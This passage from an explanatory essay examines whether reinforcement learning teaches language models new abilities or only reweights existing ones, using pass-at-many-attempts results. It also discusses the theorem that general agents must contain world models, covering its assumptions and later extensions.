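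RL thus seems to preserve more of the knowledge that a model gained by predicting text. But a model that always answers B is close to the starting model in the table, even though its outputs no longer show how often people answer A.

### Better odds or new abilities

If RL only makes some of the model's existing replies more common, it is plausible to describe the result as the old predictor with adjusted probabilities. This description is less convincing if RL teaches the model to do things it could hardly ever do before.

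*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the modest reading. The researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Across several model families, RL algorithms and kinds of problem, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The original models could also already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models produced.

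An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each, the expected share of problems solved rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model is expected to solve almost 100% and the RL-trained model 50%. RL has made the model much more useful to anyone who asks once, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

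Success in many attempts is an imperfect measure of ability, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The paper's separate analysis of the reasoning partly addresses this problem but raises another, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, and that probability may be too small to matter. If RL raises a pass rate from one in a billion to one in two, calling the change "sharpening" is formally correct but not very informative.

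The outcome also depends on the algorithm. The Qwen model trained with MaxRL solved slightly more AIME problems than the original, even with thousands of attempts at each, whereas the modest reading predicts the opposite. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that RL can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training follows a curriculum. This makes sense because practice on easier problems may raise the model's pass rate on hard ones above zero.

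Research on fine-tuning more generally is also divided on how well it teaches models new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* finds that training on a stronger model's replies does add new patterns of reasoning. That fits the difference between labels and scores, since a label can give the model a reply it would never have sampled.

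### What a capable agent has to know

Even if RL eventually produced a model whose outputs no longer forecast anything, the model might still need to contain the knowledge a forecaster would use. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents that can achieve many different goals.

The proof is a procedure for extracting predictions from an agent that never states any. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can go left first and succeed if the door opens at most 40 times in 100 presses, or go right first and succeed if the door opens more than 40 times. If the door opens 30% of the time, a good agent goes left, because that is far more likely to succeed. The observer repeats the test with other thresholds. The agent's choice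 switches at around 30, which reveals that the probability is about 30%.

In general, if p is the true probability of a result, the error of the observer's estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible one. With p at 0.3, a δ of 0.1 and sequences of 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.07. With 10,001 subgoals it is at most 0.007. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

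The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The same action in the same state must always have the same odds of each result. The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and that the limit on its failures holds for every goal up to the given length. Richens and colleagues tested agents that violated the last assumption, in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still shrank as they became able to handle longer goals.

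*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, which is closer to how people use language models. For agents that act at random, the extended proof requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

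The result from Richens and colleagues doesn't cover agents that only need to achieve goals with their next action. They construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the probabilities of the outcomes, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. The result also doesn't cover an agent trained for a single reward, unless the agent turns out to be good at many other goals.

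The term "world model" causes some confusion here because researchers use it for anything from predictive models of an environment to video generators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Alexander uses it for whatever a brain or a language model has learned that helps it predict. Richens and colleagues mean the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. They prove that an observer can work out these probabilities from the agent's choices, but they don't claim that the agent uses them to plan. Their result doesn't depend on the training method, so it could apply to an agent trained without any prediction loss.

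The theorem implies little about a chatbot that only writes, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so there are no probabilities of different outcomes to learn. It is more relevant when something responds to the model, such as a user, a program or a website. These seldom meet the theorem's assumptions, since users have thoughts that the model can't see and websites change. But the reasoning suggests that a model able to pursue long and varied goals while interacting with them would need accurate expectations about how they respond. This is close to the knowledge that Sutton found missing from models that only imitate text, and RL could require a model to have it without ever scoring its predictions.
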